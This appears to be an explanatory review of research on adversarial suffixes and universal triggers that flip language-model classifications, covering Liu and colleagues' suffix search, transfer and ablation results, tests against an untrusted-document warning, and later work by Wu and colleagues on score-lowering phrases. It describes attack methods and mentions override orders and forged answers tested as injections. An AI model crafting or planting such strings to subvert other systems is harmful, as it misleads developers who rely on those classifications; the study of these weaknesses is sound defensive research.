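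One suffix per dataset flipped 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note of similar form flipped none. The suffixes' success rate ranged from 10% for news stories and scientific abstracts to 67% for patents.

Liu and colleagues then tried each suffix on the other eight datasets. The paper's headline result is that the suffix found on full scientific papers, where the question was about computer science, flipped 90% to 100% of the 20 documents in each of five other datasets. Most suffixes transferred much less well, and the average flip rate over all 72 combinations of suffix and new dataset was 18%.

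Oddly, the most successful suffix flipped the answer for only half of the scientific papers it was meant for. Those papers were the longest texts in the study, at about 2,800 tokens, while the documents in the five other datasets averaged between 50 and 283. A suffix that can change the answer for a long paper may have a stronger effect on a short text. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the same suffix flipped the answer for 45% of the court decisions, which are nearly as long as the papers.

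This transfer is hard to attribute to any one task's data. No pattern in a collection of patents could explain why the same string makes Jev deny that a news story is about sports. The tasks share only the model and a yes/no answer. But Jev must have learned to answer yes/no questions from some training data, which could contain artifacts of its own. Liu and colleagues couldn't check this because they could only query the model.

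### Surface pattern or instruction

A language model might also change its answer because it is following an instruction in the added text. SNLI models could not follow instructions, so this explanation did not apply to "nobody". Liu and colleagues considered it and argued that the suffixes work as a surface pattern, meaning that particular words push the answer toward "no" regardless of the instruction they appear in.

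As part of their case, the researchers report that plain requests to answer "no", orders to ignore earlier instructions and even an answer forged to look like Jev's changed no correct decision in 10,240 comparisons on a separate email task. The successful suffixes contain no direct request for a label. Several resemble a second, garbled question about whether the negative answer is right, and the researchers think Jev treats this as evidence about the real question.

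They also altered the suffixes and tested them again. In this second run, the originals flipped 122 of the 264 documents, or 46%. Every altered version flipped 4% or less:

| Change to the suffix | Documents flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Remove the word "question" | 4% |
| Swap the answer word for its opposite | 3% |
| Remove the answer word | 0% |
| Shuffle the words | 0% |
| Keep only the answer word | 0% |

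Some of these results fit both explanations, because shuffling an instruction or removing the answer it specifies would also spoil it. Removing "question" is a better test because that word isn't an instruction.

The search also made the suffixes fragile. It stopped soon after a suffix began to work, then deleted every word that wasn't needed. In the second run, the original suffixes raised the average probability of "no" only to between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. Many answers therefore flipped by a narrow margin, and a change that slightly weakened the suffix could undo all of those flips. Measuring how much each word contributed would require the change in probability for each altered version, but the study reports only the share of answers that flipped.

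Two further tests separate the explanations better. In one, the researchers added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and to ignore any instructions in it. In the other, they asked the same question in multiple-choice form. If the suffix works as an instruction, the warning should weaken it, and it should affect both forms of the answer. The results depend on which suffixes one looks at. Five of the nine share most of their wording, and the other four vary more:

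| How Jev was asked | Flipped by the five similar suffixes | Flipped by the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 80 of 150 | 42 of 114 |
| Yes/no question with the warning | 148 of 150 | 7 of 114 |
| Multiple-choice question | 0 of 150 | 34 of 114 |

The five similar suffixes fit the surface-pattern explanation very well. The warning was meant to make them fail, but with it they almost always succeeded. Liu and colleagues suspected that the warning was completing the pattern, because it contains words like "question" and "label". To check this, they deleted "question" from three of the suffixes. These no longer worked with the plain question, but they still flipped 76 of 90 documents with the warning.

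The other four suffixes behaved more like instructions. The warning stopped most of them, and they also changed many multiple-choice answers. The conclusion that the suffixes "do not act as instructions" is therefore too broad, although it holds for the other five.

When the researchers searched again with multiple-choice questions, they got different suffixes. On encyclopedia entries and patents, these flipped 22 of 60 multiple-choice answers but only 2 of 60 yes/no answers, as expected if the effect comes from the form of the answer. The exception was a third dataset, of short questions, where the new suffix flipped about 80% of both kinds of answer. Documents in that dataset average only 15 tokens, which is shorter than the suffix.

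These results differ from those on SNLI in a way that matters for explaining them. "Nobody" works by itself, and anyone with a copy of SNLI could have found it by counting words. On Jev, the answer word alone flipped no predictions, and the successful words concern questions and answers rather than anything in the documents. The closest parallel among the 2019 attacks is the "why" trigger for SQuAD, which also stopped working when Wallace and colleagues shuffled its words and could not be explained by word counts either.

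### The 2019 triggers on newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test the original trigger words, such as "nobody" or "zoning tapping fiennes", on a current language model. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated the trigger search in 2026, but their classifier was trained on SST and could have learned the same shortcuts as the original one.

Soor and colleagues ran a version of the 2019 search on Qwen2 and found that the resulting suffix changed zero-shot accuracy by at most three points. But they describe the weaker variant, which steps to the nearest token, so the result is little evidence of what Wallace and colleagues' main method would achieve.

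The closest to a direct test is *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. One baseline, a fixed prefix named after the 2019 method, raised scores by 0.4 points on average. The prefix may be an original trigger or a new one found with the same search. If it is an original, its failure is unsurprising, because there is no obvious reason why a string tuned to make a small classifier label film reviews negative would also cause errors in arithmetic.

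The same models were vulnerable to other fixed strings. Wu and colleagues took about 15,000 unlabeled everyday instructions and recorded the first token each model normally produced in reply. They then trained a small language model to write short phrases that made this token less probable, and chose one phrase for each of the four models. Although the search had used no benchmark questions, adding the phrases to the end of every benchmark question lowered scores by 40.2 points on average.

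Some of that loss, and perhaps a good part of it on some tasks, may occur because a short phrase at the end of a prompt can act as an instruction to give a different kind of reply. A model that follows it will score badly without having been fooled. When Wu and colleagues wrote instructions about length, format or caution by hand, and used the most harmful one for each model and benchmark, scores fell by 12.1 points on average and by 34.3 points on grade-school maths.

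A simple, direct test of the old triggers would be to ask a current model to label SNLI's neutral pairs with "cats" in front of each hypothesis, then repeat this with words that don't signal a label in SNLI, such as "spoons". If SNLI is the source of the weakness, "cats" should lower accuracy no more than "spoons" does for a model that never learned from SNLI. If "cats" lowers it more, the model has either seen the dataset or learned the association elsewhere.
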